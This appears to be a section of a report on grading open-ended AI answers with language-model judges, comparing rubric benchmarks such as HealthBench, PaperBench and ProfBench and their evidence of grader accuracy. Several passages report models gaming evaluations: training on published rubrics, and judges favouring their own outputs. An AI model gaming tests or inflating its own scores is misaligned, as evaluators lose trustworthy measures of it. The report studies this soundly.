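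In one example, a pupil wrote an essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who crossed the oceans to help people after the Second World War. On item C07, which covers the use of relevant evidence from the source text, the grader gave the essay a 2 and quoted the sentence "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." The program confirmed that this sentence was in the essay, but did not check whether the pupil had copied it correctly from the source or whether it supported the claim. The check therefore catches quotations the grader invented, but a reader still has to find poor judgments.

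RULERS next combines the verdicts into a score for each trait, such as organization. If a trait has $n$ items with verdicts $d_j$, the share of possible points is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}$$

Five items with verdicts 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, or 0.6, which becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A statistical model then converts the trait scores into a final score, using 200 answers that people have already scored. This calibration step is meant to correct a grader that is stricter or more lenient than people.

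The table shows how closely GPT-4o mini's grades agreed with human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The first two columns are for a grader that reads the ordinary rubric and gives one overall score.

| Texts | One overall score | The same, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
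| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. In the worked example, RULERS' calibration model received the essay's length and the grader's stated confidence as well as the four trait scores, while the calibrated version of the simple grader used only its overall score. People often give longer essays higher marks, so length may explain some of RULERS' remaining lead, rather than the frozen checklist and the quotations.

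Using length also makes the final score harder to audit. Two essays could get the same verdicts on all 20 items and still receive different scores because one is longer. An evaluator who cares most about transparency can freeze the checklist and require quotations, but add up the points instead of calibrating the score.

The researchers also removed one part of RULERS at a time. Removing the frozen checklist lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Kappa fell in all eight comparisons, but each drop was small compared with its margin of error. The better reason to require quotations is that people can use them to check verdicts. However, the experiments measured agreement with human scores, not whether readers found more mistakes.

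Freezing a rubric also preserves its faults. When GPT-4o converted the same rubric three times, it always produced 20 items, but the evidence they required varied. For summaries, an average of 12 items needed a quoted sentence, with a standard deviation of 7. A person should decide whether the checklist is a fair version of the rubric before freezing it, because the hash shows only that nobody has changed the checklist since.

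### Open-weight and commercial graders

The developer of an open-weight model lets others download it. On all four sets of texts, RULERS matched human grades at least as closely when it used the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B as when it used the commercial GPT-4o. An open-weight grader can still be somewhat less accurate than a commercial one on harder material, as gpt-oss-120b was on RuVerBench's long coding records.

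The two kinds of grader differ mainly in who controls the model. Neither is guaranteed to give the same verdict every time. The International Network's guide warns that responses can vary even at temperature zero, for example because a provider processes several requests together.

| | Open-weight, run by the evaluator | Commercial, run by a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Can the grader disappear? | Not if the evaluator keeps a copy | Yes |
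| Can it change without notice? | Only if the evaluator changes the files, software or hardware | Yes |
| Who can rerun it? | Anyone with suitable computers | Anyone with an account, until the provider withdraws it |
| Common faults | Wrong prompt template, faulty software or a compressed copy | Changes in the provider's configuration |

Evaluators who run a model themselves can make new kinds of mistakes, but they can catch many of them by first running a few questions with known results.

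Even a reliable grader won't reproduce every total. GPT-5 mini repeated its verdict on 97.2% of criteria in *Rubricon*'s test. If verdicts repeat independently at that rate, all ten verdicts on a ten-criterion rubric will stay the same only 75% of the time ($0.972^{10}$), so an outsider who regrades the answers should expect at least one changed verdict in about a quarter of them. The average score should change far less. If the evaluator publishes how much results usually vary between reruns, outsiders can tell whether a difference is larger than expected.

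NFHA calls for a written plan for replacing a grader. The most important part is to keep the responses and human labels to test the new grader on. If the old grader is still available, the evaluator should run both graders on every response and publish both sets of scores. Otherwise, readers may not be able to tell whether a change in the ranking comes from the models or from the new grader.

### Reasons for keeping rubrics private

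Developers can train models on a published rubric. A model could learn to mention one expected false positive and ask for a new trial whenever a question involves subgroups, without getting better at judging other weak evidence. Withholding a few questions may not prevent this. ISED points out that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so the risk falls substantially only if a large proportion of the test is withheld. How much to withhold is still in dispute.

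Other rubrics contain dangerous information. A rubric that lists every step a correct answer must contain can tell readers how to make a weapon, even though the question may reveal little. RAND withheld its biology rubrics. For such tests, ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they created and validated the data, and possibly publish harmless invented examples.

An evaluator that uses a commercial grader sends the rubric to the grader's provider with every answer, and that provider may also be the developer of a tested model. Running an open-weight grader on the evaluator's own computers keeps the rubric private, since the tested model needs to receive only the questions.

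### Full release, partial release and trusted testers

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every question, criterion and verdict | Developers can train on the test |
| Public sample, private test set | The quality of the rubrics and grader on the sample | They have to trust that the private part is similar |
| Testing by a trusted third party | Whatever the third party reports | They have to trust its skill and independence |

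Private questions, like hidden criteria, can reveal that a model was trained on the test, as long as the evaluator splits the questions at random. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 private ones. The margin of error for the difference is about 8.4 points, so the 10-point gap is good evidence that the model has learned the public questions. With 100 questions in each part, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence.

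An evaluator can publish the hash of a private rubric before testing begins. If the evaluator later shows an auditor the rubric, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the criteria after seeing the scores. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long rubric, though someone might guess a very short one by trying likely wordings.

The US government now offers a form of third-party testing through NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program. Outside experts submit unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests itself, so developers never see the data. AITE started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases.

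According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program's first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and are for models that handle images as well as text. NIST warns that results on so few tests may not predict how well a model performs elsewhere.

The same arrangement could protect a private rubric, but it limits what the public can check. The AITE leaderboard will list the dataset, task, metric, scores and uncertainty for each model. For open-ended answers, this information would not be enough to find a badly worded criterion or an overly lenient grader. A third party should at least publish the grader's error rates against human labels and let a second organization with the necessary clearance inspect a sample of verdicts.

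Third-party testing can also create a conflict over secrecy, because the evaluator wants to hide the questions from the developer, who wants to keep the model private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) found that existing methods rarely addressed the evaluator's side. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test meant to protect both, which ran confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected computing environment. Its partners included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests. This helps the two parties, but the public still has to trust their report. With open-ended answers, the grader would also have to run inside the protected environment to keep the rubric from leaving it.

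ISED suggests giving the public enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments more sensitive material, and developers the detailed findings they need to fix problems. A rubric on a hazardous subject needs a trusted third party to audit it. For a rubric on an ordinary subject, publishing a sample and keeping the test set private seems the best compromise, and the evaluator can release everything once new questions have replaced the old ones.

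### What official guidance asks for

NIST's main document on this subject is AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models released in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary, voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. In early December, NIST's updates included newer drafts but no final version of AI 800-2.

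The NIST draft's advice on sharing results is fairly mild. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Publishing both would still give readers much more to check than the AITE leaderboard does.

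The International Network's July guide builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for much of the detail. The guide is firmer than the draft about keeping records, but evaluators can keep a judge log without publishing it. The guide also requires evaluators to check an LLM grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results, so anyone converting a multiple-choice test will need other advice on writing the rubric.

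The European Union goes further for developers that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the International Network's guide, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires them to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and have both internal validity (the result is sound) and external validity (it holds outside the test). The guide does not define reproducibility when a language model does the grading. A sensible standard would be that regrading the same responses gives the same conclusion within a stated margin, since identical verdicts are too much to expect. A developer can't show this if the grader no longer exists.

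Two other NIST drafts from the summer of 2026 are less specific. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a set of tests around an organization's goals. It mostly concerns what to test, so it has little bearing on how to report a graded score. Comments closed on October 6. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, NIST AI 300-1, 2026) is closer to the subject because it offers templates for what organizations tell the public about their AI. NIST took comments on that draft until September 16 and said the next version might be final.

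### Criticism of the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers object that AI 800-2 treats repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is very different from one that fails a different 30% each time. The first has faults that its developer can find and fix, but a single run would give both agents a score of 70%. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. The same argument applies to graders, because taking more votes helps only if a grader's errors are random.

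They also argue that transcripts help others reproduce results and are necessary for judging safety. They had a language model check complete transcripts of customer service agents against fixed rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate its severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which nobody could have seen from the final accuracy scores.

NFHA and 17 other organizations argue that the most important decisions concern what to measure, and that the draft gives too little guidance on discrimination. They want evaluators in areas such as housing and employment to test whether a model treats people differently by race or another protected characteristic, and to report results separately for each group. Evaluators of housing advice could publish every verdict and still miss racial steering if no criterion covered it. Outsiders can notice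 such an omission if the rubric is public, but if it is private, someone with access has to look for it.

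## Evaluations that already grade open answers

This section compares six large evaluations built around rubrics. OpenAI developed four of them: HealthBench (with its successor HealthBench Professional), PaperBench, FrontierScience and LifeSciBench. NVIDIA developed ProfBench, and the UK AI Security Institute developed a set of long-form tasks. All six use language models as graders, but some provide much more evidence than others that the graders are right.

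### Tasks and rubric authors

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors on HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each HealthBench criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it as met or not (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' own work, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI deliberately made it hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Scores on this test therefore don't estimate how a model handles typical requests.

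*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades code instead of prose. AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without access to the original authors' code or the rubric. Each rubric took several weeks of work with one of the paper's authors. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper.

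*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both checkable short answers and rubrics. Each of its 100 published Olympiad questions has a number, a formula or a short phrase as its answer, and each of its 60 published Research problems has a 10-point rubric. Scientists wrote the Research problems to take at least three to five hours, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. The team discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, so they expect the test to be somewhat harder for those models than for others.

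*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has 80 tasks from physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. One task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets. The expert who wrote each task also wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it and labeled three models' answers, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

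The ProfBench team banned language models from all of this work, partly because of the results of an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written both the criteria and the reference answers for that benchmark, and it then scored far above every other model, with more than 97% of the maximum on all four scales.

The UK AI Security Institute's tasks ask for step-by-step instructions for a person to follow in a laboratory. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink give the example of making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good answer puts the gene in the chloroplasts, which have their own DNA and do not pass it on through pollen. Domain experts wrote the rubric, but Pencharz and colleagues caution that a small group of these experts decided which requirements matter for success.

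*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is the largest of the expert-written sets. It contains 750 biology tasks with 19,020 criteria, written by 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience. About half of the tasks include files such as images, gene sequences or instrument data. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks and judged them realistic, well grounded and useful in over 96% of their ratings. Those ratings support the choice of tasks but are not evidence that the grader applies the rubrics correctly.

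Even after that much review, a rubric can conflict with its question. One LifeSciBench task provides data from a cervical cancer sample and asks for "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies", with figures for the recommended targets. But the rubric gives points for five possible targets, at 3 points each. It also gives 30 points for analyzing the sample, 25 for the recommendation, and 6 for figures on one of the five targets, F3. If figures on the other four also earn 6 points each, the total is exactly 100.

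An answer that covers only the rubric's two recommended targets can then earn at most 30 + 25 + 18 = 73 points, just above the pass mark of 70. An answer that recommends only one target, as the question allows, can earn at most 53, so it fails. A careful scientist might compare all five targets before choosing, but the question does not ask for that comparison in the answer.

### From points to a score

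HealthBench and ProfBench both score a response by dividing the points it earned by the points available. ProfBench weights its criteria from 1 for "additional" to 4 for "critical". About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% concern finding the right information, and 3% concern style.

PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. The grader passes or fails only the lowest-level criteria, called leaves, and a program combines the verdicts into a replication score by weighted averages, as in the RAND team's weighted tree. A leaf's influence depends on every weight above it. Suppose a paper has two main contributions, the first with weight 3 and two equal leaves, the second with weight 1 and ten equal leaves. Each leaf under the first is worth $0.75 \times 0.5$, or 37.5% of the score, and each leaf under the second is worth 2.5%, so a wrong verdict on a leaf under the first changes the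 score fifteen times as much.

Each leaf covers whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper, so agents can get credit for part of the work. Before grading, the team runs the submitted code on a fresh machine, so the grader can check actual output instead of relying on numbers the agent wrote into its files.

FrontierScience counts an answer to a Research problem as a success if it earns at least 7 of 10 points, so a score of 25% means that a quarter of the answers reached 7. LifeSciBench reports both the average share of points earned and the pass rate, with a pass mark of 70%. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for biology, earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Because the two measures can differ this much, comparing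 a FrontierScience pass rate with a ProfBench average would make little sense.

The UK long-form tasks are scored in levels from 0 to 10. The grader stops at the first failure, so an answer reaches level $k$ only if it meets every requirement at levels 1 through $k$. A plan at level 5 or above counts as "feasible". Stopping at the first failure suits laboratory work, where one missing step can ruin everything after it, but it hides differences between answers. Pencharz and colleagues give the example of two plans that both score 2 because they lack the same component, although with it one would score 3 and the other 8. They therefore also report partial credits, which treat the requirements as a flat list, with each requirement worth 1 to 4 points.

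A ladder also compounds the grader's mistakes, as does any rule that requires every criterion to be met. If each of the first five levels adds one requirement, and the grader independently rejects 5% of the requirements that an answer meets, it will score a perfect plan below level 5 about 23% of the time. The institute runs the grader ten times and takes the median, which reduces only random errors.

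### How the developers checked their graders

ProfBench has the most complete check of agreement between experts. Experts labelled 7,347 response-criterion pairs, and two other experts in the same field relabelled 1,127 of them. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters) of 0.912.

Wang, Jung and colleagues scored possible graders on the public half of the data. Their main measure builds on the F1 score. For the verdict "met", with $TP$ correct "met" verdicts, $FP$ false passes and $FN$ false fails, it is

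$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". A grader that marks everything as "met" gets zero for "unmet", so it cannot score above 50%.

They also tested whether a grader favours particular models. For each of the three models whose answers the experts had labelled, they subtracted the human pass rate from the grader's pass rate. The bias index is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest. GPT-4.1 was too lenient with all three models, by 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0 points, so its bias index is only 0.9.

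| Grader | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Cost of grading the public half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 1.0 | $41.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed reasoning effort | 78.7% | 0.5 | $0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 0.9 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9% | 13.8 | $0.56 |

The team chose gpt-oss-120b, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. High effort on every criterion would have raised the bias index to 3.0. They picked this mixture using the same labels they used to measure it, so its small lead over low effort on every criterion may not persist on new data.

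A macro-F1 of 79% is well short of the experts' near-perfect agreement with one another, but the errors largely cancel out in the totals. For the three models with human labels, the grader's overall scores differed from the human ones by 0.7 to 1.3 points. This is good evidence that the totals are sound for similar models, though the team tested over 40 models in all. Scores by subject are less trustworthy, because the chosen grader's macro-F1 was 90% in physics but only 69% in chemistry.

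PaperBench includes a separate test, JudgeEval, for its grader. People graded attempts to reproduce five papers, and Starace and colleagues compared language models' verdicts with the human grades. The costs are for grading one attempt at one paper.

| Grader | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |

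They chose o3-mini, which picks the ten most relevant files and then grades each leaf in a separate call. An F1 of 0.83 is respectable for such long and technical evidence, and they acknowledge that the grader is less accurate than an expert. The test has two weaknesses. Some of the graded attempts were modified versions of the original authors' code, whose mistakes may differ from those in an agent's work. The F1 also weights every leaf in a paper equally, while the replication score does not, so a grader with an F1 of 0.83 could be close to the human score or far from it, depending on which leaves it gets wrong.

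For HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of doctors. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. The value of that result depends on how often the doctors agreed.

FrontierScience offers much less evidence that its model grader is reliable. One of its guidelines for Research problems is that the model's judgments "did not meaningfully differ from human judgments", but the main text gives no agreement figure. Wang, Lin and colleagues call the rubric method experimental and list its reliability as a limitation. Grading the Olympiad questions requires less evidence of reliability, because the grader only has to compare an answer with a reference.

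GPT-5 grades the Research answers by reading the whole rubric and returning a single point total. It was also one of the models tested, and it tied for first place with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, a result the researchers call surprising. Self-preference could be part of the explanation, since Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated its own HealthBench answers. Regrading the same answers with a model from another developer would help settle whether it is.

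LifeSciBench describes a better check of its automated grader than FrontierScience does, but its main text gives no results either. Liu, Ho and colleagues had independent experts score a sample of responses with the same rubrics, then compared the experts' scores and pass-or-fail decisions with the grader's. They list the measures they used, including correlation and average error, without giving the values.

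The UK team found that its grader was too lenient. The grader judged 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. Under the institute's procedure, two experts review five randomly chosen feasible answers per task. They lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they saw. The experts followed the rubric strictly, so the disagreement was about how to apply it. In many cases, the plan used a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), although the rubric required a named one.

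If every lowered score fell below 5, and o1-preview's plans were typical of the sample, only about 26% of its plans would be feasible instead of 86%. Pencharz and colleagues do not state how many fell that far, so the true figure could be much higher. Checking only the plans graded feasible also misses good plans that the grader rejected. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader rejects some plans because they use a valid method that the rubric doesn't list.

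The same team writes that, after several rounds of revision, its results correlate strongly with expert grades. Both findings can be true, because a grader that ranks plans well can still pass far too many of them. Passing too many is a serious error when testing whether a model can give workable instructions.

Some developers check one model's verdicts against another model's. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), by Ruan, Nair and colleagues, tests models on long professional documents such as legal case summaries. They justify using GPT-4o as the only grader by citing its agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks). Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than ProfBench's comparison with experts.

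### What outside researchers found

Outside tests of HealthBench have been less favourable than OpenAI's own. Pombal and colleagues found that graders favoured their own answers, and the graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* often gave the same verdict when the criteria were reversed. Both studies also used graders other than GPT-4.1, so they show more about the risk of grading with HealthBench rubrics than about OpenAI's published scores.

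Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional, which lowered scores by about one to three points but did not change the ranking of models. A claim that a model beats doctors by only two or three points would therefore be doubtful.

The Decoder also points out that OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical setup and how much from how OpenAI built the benchmark.

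Doctors scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. One possible reason is that they write shorter answers, while a rubric gives credit for every point an answer covers. In ProfBench, setting GPT-5 to write less made its reports 31% shorter and lowered its score by 3.0 points. Longer reports raised the score by only 1.1 points. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, although a doctor's brief reply may leave out far more than a shortened GPT-5 report does.

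*Rubricon* reports a kappa of 0.56 to 0.58 on ProfBench. This is close to what ProfBench's original results would predict, since a macro-F1 of 79% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57 if met and unmet criteria are about equally common. Two teams using different prompts thus found similar accuracy, which makes ProfBench's figures more credible.

### Keeping people as the final graders

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

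A person can reject a result for a fault that no rubric author thought of, and accept an unusual solution that would fail a strict criterion. The score is also easier to interpret than a replication score of 21%, because it compares the result with work that a client paid for.

The main drawback of expert grading is the labour it takes. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at one PaperBench paper. Grading a single attempt at all 20 papers would therefore take hundreds of hours, and grading each new model would take as long again. Using o3-mini to grade all 20 costs about $1,320. A different panel of experts may also apply a different standard, so a comparison between models graded a year apart is only reliable if the graders rescore some of the old work.

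A single overall judgment is also less useful for finding out what went wrong. A developer can see from a PaperBench rubric tree that an agent wrote the code but never ran it, but would need a written explanation to learn as much from a rejected freelance project.

The UK team uses a cheaper compromise, in which a language model grades every answer and experts review a sample of those that would matter most if they were right. The institute considers a human uplift study the best way to find out whether a model helps people do scientific work, which is the question its tasks are meant to address. In such a study, one group attempts a task with a language model and another with only the internet, sometimes for weeks. This measures what people achieve instead of how good the instructions look, but it is too slow to repeat for every new model. Pencharz and colleagues say it is unclear whether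 their written tasks predict success in a laboratory, where people have to find out why an experiment failed.

### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone can run HealthBench with Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluation code. Its *HealthBench* page lists the full set, a hard subset, a "consensus" subset and a set for testing graders. The default grader in the Inspect Evals version is GPT-4o mini, while OpenAI used GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini did only slightly better than guessing on PaperBench's test of graders. Someone who keeps the default settings may therefore get a different score from OpenAI's for the same model because of the grader.

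OpenAI has also released the HealthBench Professional dataset. PaperBench's code and rubrics are public, but running the o1 agent once on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, excluding grading. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version, checks only whether the code looks correct and cuts grading costs by about 85%. It is a poor substitute for the full test, because o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

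ProfBench is much cheaper. Testing o3 with 16 answers to each public task cost $48, and the team found a way to cut this to about $12. The chosen grader is an open-weight model, so outsiders can keep using it. Half of the tasks are private.

OpenAI has similarly released 160 FrontierScience questions with their answers or rubrics and the grading prompts, and it holds back the rest to detect whether models have trained on the public ones. LifeSciBench may be harder to rerun in full. Liu, Ho and colleagues warn that licences, privacy and biological safety may limit what they release. The UK institute has described its method and one task in detail, which is enough to copy the design but not to recompute a score.

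### Scores and their dates

Most of the published scores come from models that newer ones have replaced. The table gives the best published result for each test and the date of that result.

| Evaluation | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 67.2%, GPT-5 with reasoning | 2025 |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.0, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 2026 |
| PaperBench, standard agent | 21.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 |
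| FrontierScience, Olympiad | 77%, GPT-5.2 | 2026 |
| FrontierScience, Research | 25% passed, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 | 2026 |
| LifeSciBench | 36.1% passed, GPT-Rosalind | 2026 |
| ProfBench, main comparison | 65.9%, GPT-5 | October 2025 |
| UK petunia task | 86% judged feasible, o1-preview | Models from late 2024 |

These scores show what models could do at the time, and they should not be used to judge current models. HealthBench shows how quickly such scores change. In tests from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than doctors. GPT-5 later scored 67.2%, compared with 59.8% for o3.

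OpenAI reports that seven models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 scored between 89% and 97% on the HealthBench criteria that at least two doctors had validated, and between 32% and 67% on the full benchmark. Most of the difference between models therefore comes from criteria without that extra validation. On the hard subset, GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0, which may be a negative average that OpenAI rounded up to zero.

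PaperBench scores depended heavily on how the researchers set up the agent. With the standard setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers prevented the agents from stopping early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, which reversed the ranking even though the rubrics and the grader were the same. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with PhD-level training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

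The FrontierScience Research score, by contrast, is uncertain because the benchmark has only 60 problems. The team averaged 30 attempts per problem, which removes most of the random variation in the answers. But if the 60 problems are a random sample of those that could have been used, a score of 25% still has a margin of error of up to about 11 points.

### How the six efforts compare

| Evaluation | Grader | Check against people | What outsiders can rerun | Reliability of grading |
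|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | gpt-oss-120b | Macro-F1 79%; totals within 1.3 points for three models | Public half | Shown for totals |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | F1 0.83 on five papers | Everything except a private set, at high cost | Shown for single criteria |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another | Everything | Partly shown; outside tests found biases |
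| HealthBench Professional | Language model | Outside tests compared models with one another | Dataset | Not yet shown |
| FrontierScience, Research | GPT-5 | No figure in the main text | 60 problems | Asserted |
| LifeSciBench | Automated grader | Check described without results in the main text | Depends on what OpenAI releases | Asserted |
| UK long-form tasks | Language model, median of ten runs | Experts lowered over 70% of sampled "feasible" scores | Method only | Shown to be too lenient |

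ProfBench has the strongest evidence of reliable grading, because its experts agree with one another, its grader's total scores match theirs, and a second team found similar accuracy. PaperBench also has data to support its grader, though from few papers. FrontierScience and LifeSciBench have careful rubrics and expert reviewers, but they provide little evidence that the grading is accurate. The UK tasks have the weakest measured grader, but their developers published the failure and explained its cause, so their scores are easier to interpret than a high score from a grader with no reported error rate.
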